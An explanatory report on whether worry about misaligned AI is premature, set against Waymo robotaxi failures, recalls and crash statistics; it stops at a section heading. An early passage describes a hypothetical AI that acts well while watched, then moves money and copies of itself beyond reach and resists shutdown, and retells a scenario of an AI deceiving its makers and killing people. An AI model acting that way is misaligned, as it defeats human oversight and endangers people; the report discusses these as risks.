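# Are concerns about AI acting against human welfare premature? The comparison with near-term failures

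## What is being compared, and what "premature" can mean

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) to deal with first. Some worry that AI systems with wide autonomy will come to act against human welfare across a whole society. Such systems act for long periods and across many tasks without a person approving their steps. Critics call that worry premature. They say that AI products already fail in everyday use and that those failures should be fixed first. Their usual example is a driverless car that meets a situation its tests never covered. Those who worry about the society-wide danger reply that it may arrive before anyone is ready for it.

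People have argued about this since at least 2015, when AI could do far less than it can now. They tend to repeat the same points, partly because "premature" can mean several different things.

### A closed lane and a hidden goal

The everyday kind of failure is a reliability failure, in which a system does its assigned task wrongly without pursuing any aim of its own. In the spring of 2026, Waymo robotaxis drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Seven of them passed between the closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18 alone, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one, said it went 70 miles an hour down the construction lane and that he and his fiancée felt "completely helpless". In June Waymo recalled all 3,871 robotaxis that ran its fifth-generation driving software, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.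 In its recall report to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), Waymo wrote that the software prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognize the construction zone. In November, after California had barred Waymo from its state freeways, the company filed another recall over closed lanes, Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

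A closed lane like this is an edge case, a rare situation that a system handles badly because its design, training or tests did not cover it, so the car can fail without wanting anything.

We can call the other worry the long-range concern, though the name doesn't imply a date. In a hypothetical case, a system handles purchasing, software and accounts for thousands of firms. Training has left it with a goal its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. It does good work as long as people check on it. Later it moves money and copies of itself out of their reach and blocks every attempt to switch it off. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the fear similarly, as a system autonomous enough to fool its overseers, slip past safeguards and resist a shutdown.

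The most extreme versions end in human extinction. In one ending of "AI 2027", a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI waits until its makers believe they have solved the problem of its goals, delivers cures and prosperity, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a sceptical essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker (November 2026), retells this story and notes that Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

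These two failures differ in kind as well as size. The robotaxi drove badly, and better driving software would have kept the cars out of the closed lanes. The imagined system is good at its job but uses its skill for a harmful goal, so a more capable version with the same goal would be more dangerous.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The charge of prematurity became well known through Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In late February 2015, an interviewer asked him about the wilder fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Ng replied, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He granted that pollution might one day be killing colonists on Mars and would then be a pressing issue, but it was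 "just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might appear in hundreds or thousands of years, without claiming to know when, but it was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that", and he was more worried about jobs.

Over the next two years Ng kept using the comparison but gave different reasons for it. In a *Wired* interview that Ciencia en Canoa (2015) reposted, Ng said that "the future is so uncertain" that he could not tell what would happen in five years. In a later Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng wrote that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". In 2017 Ng told an audience at Stanford's business school that the hype about evil AI served to whitewash the loss of jobs (Stanford GSB, 2017).

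*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of such objections, quotes a common rejoinder that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are putting enormous resources into more capable AI. A better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people will breathe there. This answers the suggestion that nobody is heading toward the danger, but it is a weaker reply to Ng's remark about productive work. Someone who knows that the colonists will need air knows what to build, whereas in 2015 it was much less obvious what someone worried about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should build.

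Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI lab, was milder at the time. A participant in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (2015), where "UFAI" means unfriendly AI, summarized his remarks from a recorded discussion. According to this summary, LeCun said that human-level AI was not near, but that Musk was right that important issues would arise once it was. He said people should discuss the matter but not yet act on it, because there was some risk, but less than the public believed.

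LeCun's position then hardened. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which LeCun called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and put any risk of one at least a few decades off. In a passage he marked as not entirely serious, he added that it would take "many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. Later, according to TIME, he dismissed such fears as "preposterous". His objection was no longer about timing, because someone who thinks a disaster would require absurdly bad engineers has no reason to start worrying when the date gets closer.

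### Four claims in one word

Ng's remarks, put side by side, contain four separate claims:

- The danger is far off.
- Nobody can forecast it.
- Nobody can do anything useful about it yet.
- Attention to it costs something now.

A person can hold any one of these without the others, and the first two are in tension. If the next five years are unforeseeable, it is hard to be sure that something is hundreds of years away. One commenter in the 2015 thread made this point on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization that had long warned about advanced AI. The commenter wrote that the institute thought uncertainty should stop people from assuming they had enough time, and that it did not claim the danger was certain to come soon.

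Whether concern about a distant danger is premature also depends on the lead time, which is how long it takes to develop a protection and put it in place. A danger thirty years away is urgent if the protection takes forty. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make roughly this argument when they write that safety mechanisms may take longer to develop than the AI they are for.

In a 2015 interview quoted in the same survey, the computer scientist Michael Littman gave a sharper version of Ng's claim that nothing useful can be done. Littman was happy for people to raise awareness and sketch possibilities, but thought proposing specific mechanisms was like designing airbags before anyone had come up with cars. This objection depends on the state of the technology, so it can stop applying. Once even primitive systems exist, people can make them fail on purpose and learn from the results. Ambartsoumean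 and Yampolskiy reply along these lines that AI systems already operate in the world, and that researchers have published a good deal of safety work without waiting for superintelligence.

Concern about AI acting against human welfare could divert attention from near-term failures whether or not the danger is close, or even real. How much it diverts depends on whether the two concerns draw on the same people, money and political patience.

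Later sections test the claims in turn, each against different evidence: the record of past forecasts, the methods for putting a probability on something that has never happened, how long protections have taken in the past, and data on where attention and money go. None of these claims is that the danger is unreal. "Premature" implies that there will be a right time to worry, though some people who use the word don't believe that.

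### The trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

The usual labels add to the confusion. Writers on AI commonly divide its problems into near-term and long-term ones, and divide each other into camps the same way. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called these camps "presentists" and "futurists".

When Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how people used the labels, they found four different scales underneath:

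- capabilities: today's systems, or much more advanced ones
- impacts: effects on society now, or far into the future
- certainty: well-understood problems, or speculative ones
- extremity: problems of any size, or only very large ones

Even a single author could switch between scales. One policy guide defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by how advanced the AI would have to be.

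Self-driving car accidents are among their stock examples of a near-term issue, and a robotaxi in a closed lane sits at the near end of all four scales. The long-range concern, as people pictured it in 2020, sat at the far end of all four. The labels feel natural for these two cases, but many others fall elsewhere. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask, for example, whether injustices from algorithms already in use might entrench inequality for a very long time, which would be a lasting effect of present technology. The scales also leave out the difference between being bad at a task and pursuing the wrong goal. A reliability failure in a very advanced system could do enormous damage, while a misaligned system could do a small amount of damage today.

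This muddle has affected debate about superintelligence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who describe this exchange, think the real disagreement was over how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now. They also read Ng's Mars remark as doubt about whether the work could be productive.

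Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, had already called the split a mistake. They argued that people worried about the far future should care about present issues, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could shape what comes later. They also argued that people working on present harms could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

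Since then, concern about advanced AI has stopped being tied to a distant date. By 2026, many of the people most alarmed about it were talking about the next few years.

### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought private firms should not be making such a decision alone. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he did not call it fake.

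Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety from the leading labs since 2023. Axios reported that it drew more than 110 million views within about a day. Much of its impact came from the support of a colleague who stayed, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right, that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

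Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). These are personal judgments, and no such disaster has occurred. An automated monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, therefore classified Coxon's warning as a "hazard", meaning plausible future harm, rather than an "incident" (OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026)).

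Critics answered quickly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that AI is already doing harm, but that he does not believe machines are trying to take over now or will be any time soon, and that nobody has convincingly explained how they would kill everyone (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). The science writer Philip Ball argued that the industry has imposed the story of extinction by AI on everyone else, and that people should contest that framing rather than the percentages (Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said people should of course worry about the apocalypse, but that it was "stealing all the attention" from effects on jobs and schools (Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).

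### Who holds which claim now

Marcus comes closest of these critics to saying that the danger is far off, but he still expects superintelligence eventually. Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano flatly deny that the danger is far off.

Doubts about forecasting have developed since Ng said he didn't know what the next five years would bring. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call extreme AI danger a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero. Ball's objection is different because he would distrust the story even if someone produced a better estimate of the risk.

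The claim that nothing useful can be done is now made mostly as a complaint that no one explains what to do. Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, objected that Coxon never says what anyone is supposed to do. Marcus adds that the safety work of the "doomers" has not yet produced a demonstrated, working solution to the core problem. Some people who are alarmed about AI concede much of this. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). But Ng claimed that no useful work can be done, which is different from saying that no one has a solution yet.

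The critics now mostly object to the attention these concerns receive, though they disagree about the harm it does. Marcus thinks a decade of doom talk has made the AI companies richer and more powerful. Mollick thinks it crowds out policy on jobs. Mollick's objection is the hardest of these to answer with a forecast, because he already accepts that the danger deserves worry.

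## How self-driving software fails in situations its tests did not cover

Car companies must describe any safety defect they find in their cars to NHTSA, which publishes the descriptions. Waymo's filings are therefore an unusually detailed record of everyday AI failure, covering what the cars did, what the company thinks went wrong and what it changed. They also give some idea of what it would take to deal with such failures "first".

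### From the sensors to the steering

A robotaxi carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception software turns the sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as the position and speed of a truck or the location of a line of cones. Prediction software estimates where moving objects will be over the next few seconds. A planner compares possible paths, balancing collision risk, traffic rules and progress toward the destination, and sends the best one to the software that steers and brakes. Some companies train much of this chain as a single network, which makes the stages less distinct, but the same kinds of error can still occur.

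Self-driving software sometimes fails to recognize important features of the road. On April 11 and 19, 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs", the company wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

The software may also register a hazard and give it too little weight. This is one of the two causes Waymo gave for the closed-lane incidents in the Bay Area in May. Putting other hazards first is sometimes right, such as when a truck swerves toward the car and the car has to knock over a cone to avoid it. It becomes a problem if a much smaller hazard is also enough to send the car through the cones. Waymo did not name the other hazards, and it wrote "and/or" between this cause and a failure to recognize the construction zone, so outsiders cannot tell which cause applied to which car.

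A car can also recognize a hazard and still respond wrongly. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were stopping, set off again before the bus had turned off its red lights or folded back its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The flooded-road recall of May 2026, which covered 3,791 vehicles, was similar. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a car might detect water too deep to cross and slow down without stopping.

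Engineers need to know which step failed before they can fix it. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* described the bus problem as a failure to recognize school buses, but training on more pictures of buses would do little for a car that already stops for them and then leaves too soon.

### Approved conditions and unknown dangers

Developers can reduce the risk of failure by limiting a driving system to its operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend it to work, such as particular cities, types of road, speeds and weather. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve this domain. The DMV approved a larger one for Waymo on November 21, 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, which the company sent to another state regulator. The change let Waymo extend its service to more of the state, including San Diego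 and Sacramento, and use a new vehicle, the Ojai.

A self-driving car's operational design domain lists the conditions the car is designed to drive in, but the car usually fails because of an unexpected event. If the domain includes freeways in dry weather, it also includes whatever happens on them, even events nobody thought to list.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken and the system works as designed, but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Engineers can address known unsafe scenarios by changing the software or by no longer letting the system drive in those conditions. Unknown unsafe scenarios are harder to address because nobody can write a test for a situation nobody has thought of.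 Developers test extensively on roads and in simulation to try to find these scenarios, and then have to argue that any they haven't found are rare enough to accept.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many of these unknown situations are ordinary. He defines an edge case as something missing from the training data, however common it may be in the world. A high-visibility vest is an edge case for a car whose developers kept it away from roadworks. His team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

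Familiar things can also combine in unfamiliar ways. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign, a pole and a person, all of which any reasonable training set contains. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around.

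Koopman says that any mistake a self-driving car makes without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case, which makes it a truism that edge cases cause these failures. The definition is still useful against companies that use "edge case" as an excuse, as if a rare situation could not be serious.

Some gaps come from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it is used in. If engineers collect data only on sunny days, the car may struggle in rain. They can respond by collecting data in rain. Other gaps would remain even if the data came from the right roads and weather, because some situations are too rare to appear in a sample of any practical size. Koopman compares this to learning a lottery's payouts from a million tickets. Even a fair sample of that size probably doesn't contain the grand prize.

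### The arithmetic of the long tail

Untested situations are a problem because there may be a very large number of them, each rare but together common. Engineers call this the long tail, or heavy tail.

Suppose that 100,000 kinds of situation can each make a car fail, and that each kind occurs once in a billion miles. Together they occur 100,000 times in a billion miles, or once in 10,000 miles. Now a company drives 100 million test miles. The chance that it meets any given kind at least once is

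1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^100,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

The test produces about 10,000 failures of roughly 9,500 kinds. If the engineers fix all 9,500 kinds perfectly, about 90,500 kinds remain, and the car fails about once every 11,000 miles instead of once every 10,000.

The result is very different if the same number of failures comes from only ten kinds of situation:

| | 10 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
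|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100,000 miles | 1 billion miles |
| Some failure occurs once in | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Chance that the test meets a given kind | almost 100% | about 9.5% |
| Kinds left after all the fixes | 0 | about 90,500 |
| Some failure then occurs once in | (never) | about 11,000 miles |

The two cars have the same failure rate before the fixes, but they differ in how often each kind of failure repeats. With ten kinds of failure, each occurs about a thousand times in the test. With 100,000 kinds, about nine in ten failures are of a kind that occurs only once. That share is also a good estimate of how much of the hazard remains after the fixes, a result known as the Good–Turing estimate. So a developer whose incident reports nearly all describe something new probably has most of the work still to do.

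More test driving reduces the hazard, but slowly. In the long-tail case, it would take about 700 million test miles to remove half of the hazard and about 4.6 billion to remove 99% of it.

Real roads presumably mix the two cases, with some common problems and a great many rare ones. Early testing then brings quick progress because it finds the common problems, and later testing brings much less. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development process". He thought that cars would also need to detect surprises, so that they could stay safe without identifying exactly what they were.

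The worked example is pessimistic in assuming that each fix cures only one kind of situation. A car that learns to deal with one flooded underpass may well deal better with the next, though people can only find out how far a fix carries over to new cases by trying it. Simulation can also produce variations of a situation, so developers don't have to wait for them to occur on the road. Koopman expects artificially generated training data to help, though probably not enough. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that every fix works and breaks nothing else.

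The long tail also affects the argument that present failures should come first. If the tail is heavy, engineers will never finish fixing them. Koopman asks only whether companies can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks that point is "easily a decade away", if it can be reached at all. Someone who wants present failures dealt with first therefore needs to name a stopping point, such as an acceptable failure rate, or mean only that present failures deserve the larger share of the effort.

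### Phoenix, then the Bay Area

Waymo's freeway recall of June 2026 gives some evidence on how well fixes carry over to other situations. It was a software recall, which is a formal safety-defect filing whose remedy is a software update, so the cars don't have to go to a workshop. The filing can come after the repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (May 2025) covers Waymo's recall of 1,212 vehicles over software that predated a November 2024 release.

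The freeway problem started in Phoenix, with one event on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19. In all six, the cars passed signs for closed ramps and drove into planned construction zones. An internal Waymo safety committee began reviewing the events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced what the company called operational mitigations, which included changes to help the cars recognize closures and respond to them better.

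On May 18, four weeks after that review began, the seven Bay Area cars entered closed lanes differently, by driving between the cones. Waymo did not state in the filing whether the measures it took after Phoenix also applied in the Bay Area, so this is not clear evidence that they failed. The measures could have helped in Phoenix but not in the Bay Area, because advance notice of a closed ramp can keep a car from taking that ramp, but a car already on the freeway also has to interpret the cones beside it.

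The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. On June 8, a more senior safety board decided on the recall. Waymo described the remedy only in general terms when it first filed with NHTSA on June 17, and gave the details in an amended filing on July 2.

Waymo wrote that the new software recognized freeway construction zones better and ranked them more appropriately against other hazards. The software also slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one, and it responded better to emergency vehicles around construction. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a closure. It began installing the update on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25.

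### November on the freeways

By autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. The company's next freeway filing listed eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that three more cars entered coned-off lanes on November 9.

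By then the state was taking action, and the DMV cited three Waymos that had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). These were apparently not the three cars from November 9.

In the other incident the DMV cited, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol officers who were making a traffic break, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or an accident. He was confused the first time he saw one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected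 that it might be in a construction zone, but this incident had no obvious connection to roadworks, and officers can make a traffic break anywhere on a freeway.

The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways effective November 11 and announced the ban on November 17. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the ban covers Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and commercial service. In effect, the state removed freeways from the cars' operational design domain.

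Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every other market too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had now stopped the company's freeway rides in California twice in 2026. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and it maintains that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

On November 19 the company filed two recalls. According to Rivers, each appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The June figure was 3,871, all with fifth-generation software, and the number is higher now because the fleet includes sixth-generation cars. The company still had no final remedy for closed lanes, and the cars are staying off freeways for now.

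The other November recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which one of its cars followed a police officer's directions and then something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished installing the fix on November 6, before it filed the recall.

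Waymo described thirteen events in the spring and eleven in the autumn. We can't tell from these counts whether the June remedy helped, because the fleet was growing and the number of freeway miles in each period matters as much as the number of events. The remedy may have prevented many incidents, but it didn't prevent enough of them, even though it addressed recognition, ranking and response.

After April, a closed freeway lane was no longer an unknown danger in the sense of ISO 21448, because Waymo knew about it and had assigned a committee to work on it. But lane closures vary widely in their signs, cone spacing, lighting and traffic, so a company can understand the danger well and still keep encountering closures that its fix doesn't cover.

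### When the fix itself does not hold

School buses are a different case because they are common. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. The next month it published a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 incidents with Waymo vehicles, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo updated its software and filed the recall in December. In November 2026 NHTSA announced a new inquiry into whether that update had failed. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

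This case is worse than the long-tail example, which assumes that engineers fix every failure they see and that the remaining hazard comes entirely from failures they haven't seen. Here the engineers had seen the failure many times. Koopman also points to a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train the cars to stop for buses. He suspects the cause involves end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole path from sensor readings to driving. This makes sophisticated behavior easier to get, but once the network has learned an unwanted behavior, it can be hard to find the training data that will remove it. Koopman calls this explanation speculation, and NHTSA has not yet published a conclusion.

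If Waymo cannot repair the software quickly, it can keep its cars away from the problem, as it did with floods. By April 20, 2026, before it filed the recall, it had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps, according to a letter NHTSA sent the company. A final remedy was still in development. The freeway pause in November also kept cars away from a problem that Waymo had not yet fixed.

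Narrowing the domain is probably the most dependable protection against a reliability failure, because nobody has to understand the cause first. But it loses the company business, and it works only if someone can predict when and where the condition that causes the failure will occur. Waymo can close all freeways to its cars or stop service when heavy rain is forecast, but it couldn't predict when an officer will step out of view at an intersection.

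### One driver in thousands of cars

If a human driver strays into a closed lane, the next driver will usually get it right, but robotaxis running the same software release share the same weaknesses. In the June filing, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Twelve of the thirteen events in that filing happened on two days, five in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area.

This makes the number of failures across a fleet somewhat higher than the long-tail example suggests. A lane closure that lasts all night may count as one rare situation, but every robotaxi that passes meets it, and each is likely to repeat the previous car's error until a person notices and steps in. Growth also increases the total. A company that cuts its failures per mile by a tenth but drives five times as many miles will have four and a half times as many failures, and some of them will come in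 clusters.

Using identical software in every car also has an advantage, because a repair can reach the whole fleet as fast as an error can. Waymo installed the June update in every driverless car within two weeks, and it restricted freeway driving the day after the seven Bay Area events. No one could retrain several thousand taxi drivers in that time, or be sure that they had all stopped using the freeway.

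The companies rely on people for situations that the software can't handle. Remote assistants in an operations center respond when a car requests help, and Koopman thinks robotaxis would not be viable for general use without them. For this to work, he says, the car has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to act, and not make a mistake.

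Koopman considers it a huge technical challenge for a car to recognize that something is wrong, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in the situations they know least about. People can often tell that something is wrong without knowing what it is. Koopman once slowed down for a dog in the middle of the road because it looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. If he had driven between the dog and the person at the roadside, he would have hit the leash.

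Remote help can also be overwhelmed when many cars need it at once. Companies can keep costs down only if a few assistants look after many cars, which works as long as the cars get into difficulty at different times. Koopman urges companies to plan for surges in requests for help, such as during a power outage. According to eWeek, Waymo had to take its cars off the road during a blackout in San Francisco because they could not cope without working traffic signals.

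## What driving data can show about rare failures

A regulator deciding whether to allow robotaxis needs to know how often they hurt people and which situations they handle badly. But serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so a fleet has to cover an enormous distance before anyone can learn much from its record.

### How many clean miles are enough

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at an average rate of r per mile, where r is tiny. The chance that it drives one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − r, and the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn).

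Now suppose a fleet drives n miles and nobody dies. That could be luck, but luck becomes harder to believe in as n grows. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%, so they ask how far the fleet must go before cars with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in a million miles, a company has to drive it about three million miles without a failure. The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the car is safe, which also depends on how safe people had reason to think it was beforehand.

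*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied this formula to human driving. US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was lower. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish how safe the cars were before the public started using them.

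The latest full-year figure hardly changes the required mileage. NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, so a fleet would need 272 million miles. For the first quarter of 2026, the estimate in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) is 0.99, which raises the requirement to 303 million.

These distances assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for fleets that have failures, and each death increases the distance required. The table uses the 2025 human rate and Waymo's current pace of about 4 million miles a week.

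| Deaths during the count | Miles needed | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 1.3 years |
| 1 | 431 million | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 572 million | 2.8 years |
| 3 | 705 million | 3.4 years |

Measuring a rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to keep driving until 96 people had died. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for their hundred cars, and safer cars would need even longer.

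### What the formula takes for granted

The formula uses a single value of r, which assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, stated this assumption in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

Robotaxi software changes often. Waymo would have to run a single version for about 16 months to collect 272 million miles, and it changed its freeway software twice in 2026 alone. A new release keeps most of what the old one could do, so restarting the mile count with every release would be too strict. But how much the earlier miles count as evidence about the new release depends on what the engineers changed, which the formula doesn't take into account.

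Driving conditions also vary. Waymo acknowledges on its safety website that the cities in its analysis get no appreciable snow. We therefore can't infer much from its record there about how the cars would do in a Minneapolis winter.

The formula also treats failures as independent, although cars in a fleet share software and often a network. In early April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The service had announced more than 118 million driverless miles in February, but those miles would have been poor evidence about the risk of a citywide stoppage. If a thousand cars share a network for a month, they provide a thousand car-months of evidence about errors each car makes separately, such as misjudged left turns,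 but only one month of evidence about the network.

### Three crashes where people would have had 58

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. They drove 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault.

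The website gives this as 55 fewer crashes and, more exactly, a reduction of 94.82%. This implies about 58 expected crashes for human drivers (55/0.9482) and 3 actual crashes for Waymo. The city figures also add up to 3, with two crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere.

Three is a small number to build on. If crashes arrive at random at a steady rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and the exact 95% interval around an observed 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Set against 58, that is a reduction of somewhere between 85% and 99%. Waymo also publishes figures for less severe crashes, and the same arithmetic gives much larger counts:

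| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals allow for chance and nothing else. They take the human figures as exact and assume that Waymo's list of crashes is complete.

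Waymo's figures through December 2025, after 171 million miles, also work out to three serious crashes, against 38 expected for average human drivers. So Waymo had no new serious crashes in the last 100 million of those miles, in which average human drivers would have had about 20. At its own earlier rate, Waymo would have had one or two more, so having none isn't suspicious in itself.

However, a crash enters this category only if Waymo can get the police report and the police rated an injury as incapacitating or fatal. If the report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash "unknown". Waymo's federal report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes a crash in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in June 2026. A speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with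 serious injuries. This crash doesn't seem to be among the three. The police may have rated the injury lower, or their report may have arrived too late.

Missing reports could shrink the headline reduction without eliminating it. With five more serious crashes, Waymo would have 8 against 58, or 86% fewer. The reduction would fall to 50% if 26 crashes were missing.

### The people who died

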